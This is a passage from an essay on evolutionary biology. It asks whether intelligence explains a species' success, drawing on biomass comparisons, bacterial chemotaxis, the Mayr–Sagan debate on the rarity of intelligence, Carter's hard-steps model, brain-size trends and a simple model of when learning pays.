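| Biomass (gigatonnes of carbon) | 0.06 | About 70, or under 31 on a later estimate | 450 | 0.012 | No estimate |
| Energy (gigawatts) | 12,000 used | No good estimate | 70,000 stored | No estimate | No estimate |
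| Living species | 1 | Unknown | Over 300,000 | About 15,700 named, including subspecies | 4 |
| Control of the environment | Farming, building, burning fuel | Cycling carbon and nitrogen | Supplying most food and shelter on land | Digging up to 13 tonnes of soil per hectare a year | Slight |

The tree count comes from *The Woody Planet*, and the range of ants from Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*. Bacteria beat humans on persistence, range, numbers and biomass, and plants beat humans on every measure with a figure. Human energy use is remarkable mainly relative to our weight. Per gram of carbon in their bodies, humans use several hundred times as much energy as plants store, even excluding wood, which is mostly inactive. Most of that energy comes from burning fuel and never passes through a human body.

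Humans do far better when compared with other mammals, but this is recent. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025). These are live weights, which are about seven times the weight of the carbon in the animals. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, where the lead researcher works. The combined weight of all humans rose by about 700%.

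The human population grew from 1 billion to 8 billion in about two centuries, less than a thousandth of the time our species has existed. Human brains did not change much in that time, so differences in brain size cannot explain the growth. Humans would probably not have stood out from other species in numbers or biomass 50,000 years ago.

### Gould's age of bacteria

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that bacteria have always been the dominant form of life. He objected to the custom of dividing the past into an age of fishes, an age of reptiles and an age of mammals. These names follow whichever large animals seem most impressive at the time, while the most common kind of organism has stayed the same for about 3.5 billion years. He thought that we should describe life by its typical members and not by its most complicated ones, so every age has been an age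 of bacteria. (His account of why complexity increased at all belongs with the later discussion of how rare high intelligence is.)

Gould supported this with several measures. Bacteria are the oldest known form of life and the most numerous. They live in boiling springs and deep rock, where no animal could, and they get energy from a wider range of chemical reactions than plants and animals do. Other organisms depend on bacteria, which make nitrogen available to plants, and some bacteria were the first organisms to release oxygen into the air.

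He also suggested that bacteria might outweigh all other life, forests included, if enough of them lived underground. Later censuses make this unlikely. Bar-On and colleagues estimate a probability of about 90% that plants outweigh every other kingdom, and the lower estimate from Magnabosco's team widens the gap. About 90% of bacterial biomass is deep underground, where cells can take up to thousands of years to replace themselves. Bacteria above those depths, on land and in the sea, contain about 9 gigatonnes of carbon, which is still 150 times as much as humans contain.

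Gould's argument still holds after this correction, because he had other measures to rely on. Plants are also no better evidence than bacteria that intelligence leads to evolutionary success. Most of Earth's biomass is in organisms about the size of a bacterium or a tree, according to *The sizes of life*, and neither kind has a brain.

But "dominant" is one of Wilson's risky words. Being the most common type of organism is different from having the most influence on other organisms, and Gould needs separate evidence for each. Bacteria rank high on both, so nematode worms illustrate the difference better. They outnumber every other group of animals, but they make up only about 1% of animal biomass and are not usually considered dominant.

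### Comparing a species with a species

Most of the table's columns are not species, which is an obvious flaw. Bacteria are a domain, one of the three broadest divisions of life, while humans are a single species. This confusion is common. Desmond and Ramsey, for example, call tardigrades, which are microscopic eight-legged animals, a very successful species, but tardigrades are a phylum with more than a thousand species.

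Humans belong to the eukaryotes, a domain that also includes all other animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms. By Bar-On's figures, eukaryotes contain about 468 gigatonnes of carbon, nearly seven times as much as bacteria. Almost all of that carbon is in plants, so the total doesn't show an advantage for intelligence. It does show that bacteria lead on biomass only when their whole domain is compared with a small part of ours.

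Persistence is also a problematic measure of success. Bacteria have existed for at least 3.5 billion years, but the human lineage is just as old, because all living things descend from a common ancestor. Bacteria have kept a way of life as small single cells, but no one has shown that any one bacterial species is billions of years old. Species are also hard to define among organisms that reproduce by dividing in two and pick up genes from distant relatives. The four living species of horseshoe crab are also probably far younger than their lineage.

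Ants are one family, so the fair comparison is with our own family, the great apes, which has eight living species to the ants' thousands. The seven besides humans include chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals, and all seven are endangered or critically endangered.

Dividing the ant census by the number of named species gives a rough idea of a typical ant species:

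20 quadrillion ants / 15,700 ≈ 1.3 trillion ants

12 million tonnes of carbon / 15,700 ≈ 760 tonnes of carbon

The average ant species therefore has about 160 times as many members as the human species, but humans together weigh nearly 80,000 times as much. Schultheiss and colleagues think it possible that there are as many undiscovered ant species as named ones. If so, the average ant species has only 80 times as many members as we do, and humans weigh about 160,000 times as much. Some ant species are much more abundant than the average, but even all known ants combined weigh less than humans.

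A few single species come close to humans in biomass, or may exceed them. Antarctic krill, a small crustacean, contains about 0.05 gigatonnes of carbon, almost as much as humanity. The best bacterial candidate is *Prochlorococcus*, which lives near the surface of warm oceans. Pedro Flombaum and colleagues estimated in 2013 that there are about 3 × 10^27 of these cells. At roughly 5 × 10^−14 grams of carbon each, they would contain about 0.15 gigatonnes, more than twice the human figure. *Prochlorococcus* has a single species name, but its strains differ so much genetically that many biologists now think it should be split into several species.

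Cattle also rival humans on biomass. They have multiplied because humans feed, protect and breed them, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. The success of cattle on this measure therefore depends on human intelligence and doesn't require much of their own.

Humans collectively weigh far more than any species of large wild animal. Humanity weighs about 430 million tonnes, some 350 times as much as African savannah elephants, which weigh roughly 1.2 million tonnes and make up about 6% of the weight of wild land mammals other than bats. Humans also move more each year, measured as body weight multiplied by distance travelled. Human walking alone exceeds the movement of all wild land animals combined, and the human total including vehicles is about 40 times theirs.

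Humans therefore look much more successful when compared with other single species. Ranking near the top on range, biomass and energy use is extraordinary for a large animal. However, krill and *Prochlorococcus* show that a species can reach a similar biomass with a tiny brain or none, and humans do not lead in how long they have persisted or how many descendant species they have produced.

### Whether bacteria and plants are intelligent

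Some researchers reject the contrast between intelligent humans and unintelligent bacteria. Slijepcevic calls intelligence a "biological universal" and treats bacteria as active learners that solve problems. The best-studied behaviour in this debate is chemotaxis, in which bacteria move towards useful chemicals and away from harmful ones.

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims by rotating several long filaments. When the filaments turn anticlockwise they form a bundle, which pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run lasting about a second. When some of them turn clockwise the bundle comes apart, and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second before setting off in a new, largely random direction. The cell cannot steer towards food, but it can change how often it tumbles:

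1. Receptors on the cell's surface bind to an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate.
2. When few receptors have anything bound to them, an enzyme called CheA is active. It adds phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which drifts to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles.
3. When more attractant binds, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell keeps running.
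4. Over the next several seconds, another enzyme adds chemical tags to the receptors. The tags return CheA to its usual activity, even if the attractant is still there.

The tags give the cell a short memory. They reflect how much attractant there was a few seconds ago, while the receptors respond to how much there is now. If the amount has risen, the cell delays its next tumble, and if it has stayed the same, the cell tumbles at the normal rate.

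Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland confirmed in 1972 that bacteria make this comparison over time. They quickly mixed *Salmonella* into a solution with a higher concentration of an attractant, spread evenly through the liquid. No direction was better than any other, but for a while the cells swam with hardly any tumbles, as they do when approaching food.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why this works. Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second. Half its runs go towards food and last 1.5 seconds, and the other half go away from it and last 1 second. Ignoring the tumbles, one run of each kind moves the cell 30 micrometres forwards and 20 back. It gains 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds, or 4 micrometres a second, even though the direction of each run is random.

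Supporters of bacterial cognition, such as Pamela Lyon, who studies how cognition evolved, say this behaviour has the essential features of cognition. The cell senses its surroundings, retains information about the recent past, compares it with the present and acts in a way that helps it survive. It can also combine signals from several chemicals. Since neurons evolved from cells that already did such things, supporters see no good reason to say cognition began with brains.

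Critics reply that this description also fits many devices that nobody considers cognitive, such as a thermostat, which measures the temperature, compares it with a set point and acts on the difference. The philosopher Fred Adams argues that besides processing information, a cognitive organism must have internal states whose meanings help explain what it does. In *E. coli*, the chemistry seems to explain all the cell's behavior without any mention of what it thinks or wants.

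In 1969, Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food and ignores some that it can. Its preferences depend on which receptors it has inherited. This alone doesn't prove that the cell lacks cognition, since people enjoy artificial sweeteners that provide almost no energy. But a person can find out that a sweetener is useless as food and stop eating it, while the four steps above give the bacterium no way to learn that an attractant is useless.

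Chemotaxis is at most a borderline case of intelligence under the definition used so far. The cell adjusts its behaviour, but by a fixed rule and with a memory that lasts seconds.

The evidence for learning in plants is also weak. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted *Mimosa* plants a short distance. At first the plants folded their leaves, as they do when disturbed, but they then stopped, and the effect was still present a month later. This looks like habituation, the simplest form of learning, in which an animal stops reacting to something harmless. In 2016 Gagliano's team reported that pea seedlings had learned to associate a fan's breeze with light, much as Pavlov's dogs associated a sound with food. That would be much stronger evidence of learning. But Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and did not find the effect, in a study published in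 2020.

Slijepcevic goes well beyond individual organisms, describing the world's bacteria as a single "superorganism" with a natural mind, which exchanges genes and regulates the carbon cycle by a kind of computation. Bacteria do exchange genes and affect the carbon cycle. But if any process that keeps a chemical cycle going counts as computation by a mind, "intelligence" no longer distinguishes learning or problem-solving from other chemistry. A planet-wide population of bacteria also has no rivals or offspring, so natural selection could not have adapted it to think as a unit.

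If the critics are right, the organisms with the greatest numbers and biomass have no intelligence, so intelligence played no part in their success on those measures.

If Lyon is right that all life has some cognition, then bacteria have it too, but they succeed without brains, much learning, or anything like general cognition. A trait that every organism has cannot explain why some do better than others, so the question is how much cognition is worth having. Chemotaxis needs only a handful of proteins and clearly benefits many bacteria. A little information processing may be worth the energy it uses almost everywhere, while a large brain, which uses far more, may be worth it only in unusual conditions.

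## Why high intelligence is rare: Mayr, Sagan and later evidence

If a large brain is worth the energy it uses only in unusual conditions, few species should have one. In 1995 the biologist Ernst Mayr used the rarity of high intelligence to argue that astronomers should not expect to pick up radio signals from other planets. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who supported the search for such signals, disagreed. *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* is about aliens, but most of its evidence about intelligence comes from life on Earth. The exchange first appeared in a specialist newsletter, and The Planetary Society's *The Planetary Report* reprinted it in its May/June 1996 issue.

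### Mayr's argument from rarity

Mayr first observed that traits favoured by selection tend to evolve many times. He and a colleague had estimated in 1977 that image-forming eyes evolved independently about 40 times. But he wrote that high intelligence "has originated only once, in human beings."

Mayr supported this by surveying the major groups of living things. Bacteria and similar cells were the only life on Earth for 2 billion years without producing intelligence, and none of the millions of species of plants and fungi produced it later. Of the 60 to 80 main animal lineages, only the one that includes vertebrates led to what he called genuine intelligence. Of about 24 orders of mammals, only the primates led to high intelligence.

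Mayr estimated that perhaps 50 billion species have existed, of which one founded a civilisation. He started from 30 million living species and an average species lifespan of 100,000 years, but he did not show the calculation. If there had always been 30 million species, the total over 3.8 billion years would be

30 million × (3.8 billion / 100,000) = 1.14 trillion.

A total of 50 billion species would require an average of about 1.3 million alive at any one time. That is possible if life was much less diverse for most of its history. The lifespan of a species is also uncertain. The species that palaeontologists usually study lasted for millions of years, but Mayr thought those were exceptional.

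The exact total makes little difference, because one success in a billion would be nearly as striking as one in a trillion. A more serious problem is that species are not independent attempts at evolving a human-like mind. A thousand successive species of oyster, each descended from the last and living in much the same way, should not be counted as a thousand separate chances.

Mayr could think of only two explanations for why high intelligence is rare. Either natural selection does not favour it, or it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. If selection does not favour it, more intelligent variants keep arising and losing out to less intelligent relatives, and humans are the product of unusual conditions. Intelligence would then be an ordinary adaptation with a narrow use. But if high intelligence is merely difficult to acquire, it could be enormously useful to any species that had it.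 A useful trait may never evolve, just as no tortoise has evolved steel armour, though it would presumably help. We can't tell from rarity alone which explanation is right.

Mayr leaned towards the view that high intelligence is hard to evolve. He noted that brains need a lot of energy, and that our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about 5 million years ago but acquired the modern human brain only in the last 300,000 years. He followed the palaeontologist Steven Stanley in thinking that our ancestors first had to give up climbing trees, so that mothers had their arms free to carry babies whose brains were still growing. He concluded that high intelligence needs "a complex combination of rare, favorable circumstances", citing his own 1994 paper, "Does It Pay to Acquire High Intelligence?"

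This example shows that the two explanations overlap. A baby that stays helpless for longer endangers a mother who needs both hands to climb, so selection would work against a larger brain as long as the species lived in trees. High intelligence may be hard to evolve because the intermediate steps usually don't improve fitness.

### Sagan's replies and Mayr's answers

Sagan thought the relevant question was how likely evolution was to produce any creature able to build a radio telescope, whatever its shape or chemistry. Many routes might lead to that ability, and even if each was unlikely, the total probability could be substantial. He thought Mayr was instead asking how likely evolution was to take the particular route that led to humans.

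Sagan also held that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr answered that if it were better to be smart, bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart. Among more than 28 animal phyla, he found intelligence only in the chordates and "doubtfully" in the cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. But Mayr ignored the phrase "other things being equal". An oyster that could reason without any drawbacks might well do better than its neighbours. Intelligence always has drawbacks, though, so we can't tell from Sagan's principle whether real oysters would benefit from it.

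Sagan next objected that bacteria and other single-celled organisms did evolve intelligence, because some of them were our ancestors. This exposes a flaw in Mayr's list of failures. One of the single-celled lineages alive 2 billion years ago led to us, so their lack of intelligence then is not evidence against their producing it later. However, the same ancestors also gave rise to oysters, oaks and mushrooms, and Mayr was right that most of their descendants have survived without much intelligence.

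Sagan's best argument was that Mayr could not "have it both ways" about extrapolating from a single planet. If we can generalise from Earth, we should expect other Earth-like planets to have enormous numbers of species, at least one of which develops technology well before the planet's star dies. Otherwise, we can't use Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion to draw conclusions about other planets.

Founding a civilisation can be very improbable for any given species and still be likely to happen on a planet with many species. Suppose each species has an independent 1 in 50 billion chance of founding one. On a planet that produces 50 billion species, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. We don't know that the real chance per species is 1 in 50 billion, though, because a single success is also compatible with a much lower chance.

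Mayr replied that nobody had any evidence that other Earth-like planets were full of species. He added that he had been discussing the chance of detecting extraterrestrial intelligence with existing equipment, which he put at practically zero, not whether such intelligence exists. Sagan took this as a concession and said the only way to settle the matter was to keep listening.

### The phrase "lethal mutation"

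Neither Mayr nor Sagan used the phrase "lethal mutation" in their exchange, though people sometimes credit Mayr with the much gloomier view that intelligence is one. Heinberg (2025), in *Are We Too Smart for Our Own Good?*, says that Mayr reached this view late in life. The phrase may have become attached to Mayr through the linguist Noam Chomsky.

In *Linguistic ruminations on lethal mutations*, Chomsky (1999) asked, without mentioning Mayr, whether humans are "a kind of lethal mutation", given our weapons and the damage we do to the environment. He summarised Mayr's side of the debate in his 2003 book *Hegemony or Survival*, but used the phrase "biological error" instead. In a 2010 talk, *Human intelligence and the environment*, he said that Mayr had basically argued that intelligence is a kind of lethal mutation.

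This argument differs from Mayr's. A lethal mutation kills the organisms that carry it, whereas Mayr argued that high intelligence seldom evolves in the first place. He did say that civilisations are short-lived, but he was explaining why two would be unlikely to exchange signals. Chomsky also treats the average species lifespan of 100,000 years as ominous, because he thinks modern humans are about that old. Mayr used the figure as an assumption in a rough count of species. If our species is about 300,000 years old, it has already lasted three times that average.

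### Whether intelligence evolved only once

Mayr set a high standard for intelligence: the ability to found a civilisation. Only humans meet it, though he accepted that ravens, parrots, porpoises and monkeys have some intelligence. If the standard is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, intelligence has evolved several times.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from New Caledonian crows. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a tube, where two captive crows could lift it out with a hooked wire. When one crow took the hook away, the other, called Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook and pulled up the bucket. The researchers then offered her only straight wire, and she made a hook in nine of ten valid trials. Christian Rutz and colleagues reported in 2016 that crows caught in the wild bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty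 may have been applying an existing habit to a new material rather than understanding the problem and inventing a solution.

A later experiment is harder to explain in that way. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues put food in a box and gave eight crows pieces of stick and tube that were too short to reach it. Four fitted two pieces together to make a longer tool, though nobody had shown them how. One of the four also made tools from three and four pieces.

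The evidence on octopuses has also improved since Mayr's cautious remark about cephalopods. Jonas Richter, Binyamin Hochner and Michael Kuba (2016) trained seven octopuses to open an L-shaped container with food inside. They then put the container behind a clear partition with a small hole. To get the container through the hole, the octopus had to pull it and also let go or push so that it could turn. The researchers changed the angle of the container and later made the partition opaque. All seven learned to solve every version.

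Crows and humans last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably resembled a small worm. Crows and octopuses must therefore have evolved their problem-solving abilities largely separately from us, through convergent evolution. Dolphins are probably another example, as their closest living relatives are hippos. Great apes are not, because they and humans inherited much of their intelligence from a recent common ancestor. Crows and parrots could count as one origin or two, depending on how intelligent their common ancestor was.

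In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether human intelligence is unique. They quote Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke, who compared intelligence across many species and found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals. But a trait can have precursors in many animals and still be unique in its developed form. Most mammals have noses, but only elephants have trunks. Whether a trait evolved once or many times depends partly on how narrowly we define it.

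These examples rule out the simplest version of Mayr's first explanation, that selection doesn't favour intelligence. Selection seems to have favoured a fair amount of it in several very different animals, though none of them founded a civilisation. Perhaps the disadvantages of further intelligence would have outweighed the benefits, or perhaps these animals lacked something else. Octopuses, for example, can't light fires under water, and most live for only a year or two and die without meeting their young, so they can't teach them anything.

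### Whether the first intelligent species blocks the rest

Mayr overlooked a third possible explanation for why only one species has reached high intelligence. The first species to do so may prevent others from following. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued that an evolutionary innovation can be unique without being improbable, because the first lineage to acquire it takes the resources that later ones would need. Ecologists call this a priority effect.

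The first lineage can also destroy the conditions that made its origin possible, which *The Cosmic Zoo* calls "pulling up the ladder". Life began without oxygen in the air. Some of its descendants then filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which would now prevent life from starting the same way.

Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have done something similar to their close relatives. High intelligence could have evolved several times among the hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees), and our species could then have driven the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether we drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Sagan had used the same reasoning about civilisations, arguing that the Aztecs' failure to build a radio telescope doesn't show that they never would have, because Europeans destroyed their civilisation first.

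Priority effects might explain why humans have no rivals now, but they don't explain why no earlier species founded a civilisation. Humans might have prevented Neanderthals from founding one, but they can't have prevented a dinosaur from doing so 100 million years ago. Animals have lived on land for more than 400 million years, and our species has existed for less than a thousandth of that time.

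Vermeij also thought that some innovations look unique only because the evidence of other cases has disappeared. He found that seemingly unique innovations are disproportionately ancient, which is what we would expect if time had erased the other cases. He also found that, among groups with a fossil record that had fairly recently evolved an innovation known to have arisen more than once, 50–75% contained five species or fewer. Groups that small could easily die out and leave no trace.

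Mills and colleagues apply this to intelligence, and point out that we might not recognise the remains of an industrial civilisation hundreds of millions of years old. They may be right, but that is not evidence that one existed. The argument from lost evidence also works better for ancient microbes than for large-brained animals, because skulls can fossilise. If palaeontologists found a good skull of an extinct reptile with a brain as large for its body as ours, they would easily notice the brain's size.

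### Hard steps and observer selection

The physicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, argued that intelligence is rare from the time it took to appear. Humans evolved when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, roughly halfway through the 10 billion years for which the Sun will burn steadily. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should have anything to do with the lifespan of a star, so he thought it strange that the two figures were so close. He considered three possibilities for the average time that intelligent observers take to evolve on a planet like ours:

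- **Much less than the Sun's lifespan.** We should then find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
- **About the same as the Sun's lifespan.** This would be a coincidence with nothing to explain it.
- **Much more than the Sun's lifespan.** Most planets would then never produce observers, and the few that did would usually take a large part of the available time.

Carter chose the last of these. His argument depends on observer selection, which means that observers can only find themselves on a planet where observers evolved. Someone who interviews only lottery winners will never meet a loser, whatever the odds of winning. In the same way, our existence is compatible with intelligent life being common or extremely rare.

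If observers take so long to evolve on average, at least one necessary step must be "hard", meaning unlikely to happen in the time available. Carter suggested two candidates, the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

Suppose that a hard step takes 100 billion years on average, and that planets stay habitable for 5 billion. Only about 5% of planets will complete the step in time. On those that do, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the 5 billion years, so on average it happens halfway through. If there are several hard steps, which have to happen in order, their dates on the successful planets are spread out like random points along a line. With n steps, the last one happens on average when a fraction

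n / (n + 1)

of the habitable period has passed, and the average gap between steps is 1/(n + 1) of the period. Success also becomes much rarer. If there were five steps, each taking 100 billion years on average, only about one planet in 400 million would complete them all.

By Carter's original dates, humans appeared about halfway through the habitable period, which fits one hard step, or two at most. More recent models suggest the Earth will become uninhabitable in roughly 1 billion years, long before the Sun burns out. On that estimate, humans appeared 4.6 billion years into a 5.6-billion-year period, or 82% of the way through, which fits four or five steps. Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

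The five most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals and humans. According to Mills and colleagues, the average gap between them is 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.93 billion that the formula predicts for five steps in 5.6 billion years. But researchers have proposed many other candidates, and one list had ten, so some selection of steps was likely to fit.

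Carter rejected the first possibility because he found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed our arrival. Mills and colleagues think the delay is easy to explain, because the Earth was unsuitable for us for most of its history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere did not reliably reach this level until 420 to 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history so far had passed. Open fires need even more oxygen, about 88% of today's level. If each of the other candidate steps also could not happen until conditions were suitable, perhaps none of them was hard.

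The team claims only to have proposed an alternative to Carter's model that astronomers can test, not to have disproved the model. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says this criticism has reduced the impact of the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, which relies on a similar assumption about how evolution proceeds.

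A lack of oxygen explains why nothing like a human evolved before about 400 million years ago, but not why it took another 400 million years after that. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the period with enough oxygen will last about 1.4 billion years, and we arrived a little over a quarter of the way through. That timing is unsurprising if high intelligence usually takes a few hundred million years to evolve, or if it is a hard step, which can happen at any point in the period. We can't tell which is true from the timing on one planet.

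### Passive and driven trends in brain size

Sagan also claimed that fossils show an overall trend towards intelligence. Such a trend would not necessarily mean that intelligence was generally an advantage. In what biologists call a driven trend, increases are more common than decreases, perhaps because selection favours them. In a passive trend, increases and decreases are equally common, but a group that starts near a lower limit can only spread upwards.

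In *Full House*, Gould explained the growth of complexity as a passive trend. He imagined a drunk staggering at random along a pavement with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. The wall blocks him on one side, so he eventually falls into the gutter without ever trying to reach it. Life likewise began close to the lowest complexity a cell can have. Some lineages became more complex because there was no room to become much simpler, while bacteria remained the most common form of life.

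The same thing could happen with brains. Imagine 1,600 lineages that all start with a brain of 1 gram, the smallest that works. In each period, half of the lineages at each size double their brain size and the other half halve it, except that a brain of 1 gram stays the same instead of shrinking. After four periods the result is:

| Brain size | Number of lineages |
|---|---|
| 1 gram | 600 |
| 2 grams | 400 |
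| 4 grams | 400 |
| 8 grams | 100 |
| 16 grams | 100 |

The average brain size has more than tripled, to about 3.4 grams, and the largest brain is 16 times the original size, even though large brains were never an advantage. The most common size is still 1 gram.

In 1994 McShea proposed several tests to distinguish driven trends from passive ones. In a driven trend, the smallest members of a group should usually get bigger too. Subgroups that start well above the lower limit should also tend to increase, whereas in a passive trend they are as likely to decrease as increase. Mammals are useful for this second test because they all have brains far larger than the minimum an animal needs.

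Venditti and colleagues looked for trends in brain size, relative to body size, across 1,504 mammal species. They estimated how fast relative brain size had changed along each branch of the family tree and added up the change in each species' ancestry. If increases and decreases were equally likely, species with a lot of change in their ancestry would have relatively small brains as often as relatively large ones. In primates, carnivores and rodents, these species tended to have relatively large brains. They found no significant trend in any other order.

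Brain growth therefore looks driven in three orders of mammals, but not in mammals generally. The trend was strongest in primates, where brains grew along more than 80% of branches and bodies along fewer than 65%. Venditti and colleagues rule out shrinking bodies as the main reason primates have large brains for their size. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed at 23 times the background rate for mammals.

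These results count against parts of both Mayr's and Sagan's views. Most mammals do not show Sagan's general trend towards intelligence, at least judging by brain size. But relative brain size had been increasing in primates for more than 55 million years, so the human brain was partly a continuation of what came before. This makes a single "final breakthrough" less plausible as the whole explanation, though something must have sped up the process in our lineage.

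We should be careful about extending these findings to other animals. In *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) analysed 4,679 species from seven classes of animal and found that the relation between brain and body size is curved in nearly all of these classes, as it is in mammals. Older claims about relative brain size in birds or fish may therefore need correcting too.

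Even a driven trend in brain size does not prove that selection favoured intelligence. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) models mathematically how hominin brains tripled in size over 4 million years. The model reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without direct selection for larger brains. Brain size increases in the model because it is genetically correlated with late-stage ovarian follicles, which affect fertility. This correlation appears only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and something like cumulative culture. The model shows that our brains could have grown this way, though not that they did. If they did, even in humans the large brain spread partly as a side effect of selection for something else.

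## When learning pays: a model of costs and benefits

Fossils and living animals show where intelligence evolved, but not how large its benefit must be to outweigh its cost. A mathematical model can help because it lets us vary the two separately.

The philosopher Godfrey-Smith gave a general account of the benefit in *Naturalism and teleology* (2012), the opening chapter of a book first published in 1996. According to his environmental complexity thesis, the function of cognition is to enable an agent to "deal with environmental complexity". An environment is complex if it varies in ways that call for different behaviour. Lyon applies the thesis to bacteria in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*. Microbiologists already take the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are, but Lyon warns that this number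 doesn't always reliably indicate how complex the bacterium's behaviour is.

The thesis does not explain when cognition is worth having, because an oyster can also cope with a changing environment by using its shell. Complexity can even make cognition useless, since an animal has nothing to learn from events that never repeat. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths) contrasts the thesis with signal detection theory, which suggests that cognition exploits regularities in the environment through built-in biases.

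### Which kinds of change favour learning

In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens showed that whether environmental change favours learning depends on when it happens. For example, a young bird might eat red and black berries, one of which makes it ill. If red berries are harmful in every generation, an inherited dislike of red is best, because the bird avoids them without first falling ill. If the harmful colour changes from day to day, what the bird learns is soon out of date. Learning is worthwhile when the harmful colour differs between generations but stays the same for most of a bird's life.

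Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* that cognition in general is valuable for reducing uncertainty only where conditions are moderately predictable.

Two species of parasitic wasp that lay their eggs in caterpillars fit this pattern. According to Eliassen (2009), both *Cotesia rubecula* and its close relative *Cotesia glomerata* follow a simple fixed rule when their hosts are evenly spread. But when *C. glomerata* searches for a host that lives in dense clusters, it adjusts its behaviour to its recent finds. Experience is useful in this case because finding one caterpillar is a sign that others are near.

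### A model with two states

Suppose that an insect has one generation a year, and that each year is in one of two states, A or B. State A occurs with probability p, whatever happened the year before, and the whole population experiences the same state. An insect whose type matches the state leaves 2 surviving offspring, and a mismatched insect leaves 0.5 on average. (To keep things simple, the insects reproduce without mating.) Three strategies compete:

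- **Fixed:** every insect is type A.
- **Bet-hedging:** parents produce a set mixture of type A and type B offspring, without sensing which state is coming.
- **Learning:** every insect finds out the state and matches it, but loses a fraction c of its output to the costs of learning, so it leaves 2(1 − c) offspring.

Let p be 0.7. The fixed type then leaves an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55 offspring, but this figure exaggerates how fast it grows. In ten typical years, seven are in state A and three are in state B, so a single founder has

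2^7 × 0.5^3 = 16 descendants.

Steady growth by a factor of 1.32 a year would give the same total. This factor is the geometric mean, 2^0.7 × 0.5^0.3, and it determines long-run growth because each year's growth multiplies the previous year's result.

Steady growth of 1.55 a year would give about 80 descendants after ten years. That is the correct expected number, but three-quarters of it comes from cases where at least nine of the ten years are in state A, which has only a 15% chance of happening. Over hundreds of years, such a high share of A years becomes extremely unlikely, and almost every population of the fixed type ends up growing at close to 1.32 a year. The same reasoning explains why Brandon's steady type outgrew his alternating one.

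Bet-hedging reduces the damage from bad years. If a fraction x of the offspring are type A, the population multiplies by 0.5 + 1.5x in state A and by 2 − 1.5x in state B. At p = 0.7, the best value of x is five-sixths. The mixture then multiplies by 1.75 in state A and by 0.75 in state B, a geometric mean of 1.36. Its arithmetic mean is 1.45, lower than the fixed type's 1.55. But after ten typical years, the mixture has about 21 descendants, compared with 16 for the fixed type.

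Learners outgrow the best mixture only if 2(1 − c) is more than 1.36, so c must be below about 0.32. If learning reduces output by 20%, learners multiply by 1.6 a year, and those who start as 1% of a population of bet-hedgers typically make up 99% of it after about 56 years. If learning reduces output by 35%, they multiply by 1.3 a year and gradually disappear.

| Probability of state A | Growth of fixed type A | Share of type A in the best mixture | Growth of the best mixture | Highest cost at which learning pays |
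|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.25 | 37.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.15 | 67% | 1.28 | 36% |
| 0.7 | 1.32 | 83% | 1.36 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 1.52 | 100% | 1.52 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 1.87 | 100% | 1.87 | 7% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 100% | 2.00 | 0% |

Learning is most valuable when the two states are equally likely, because the insects' ancestry then gives no clue about the coming year. At p = 0.95, the fixed type is right 19 times out of 20, so it outcompetes a learner that loses a tenth of its output. Intelligence could therefore be rare even if it worked perfectly.

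### Bet-hedging as a rival to learning

With these payoffs, bet-hedging beats both fixed types whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8, so leaving it out would overstate the advantage of learning. At p = 0.5, a learner could lose up to half its output and still do as well as its competitors if they were all fixed types, but only 37.5% if some of them hedged.

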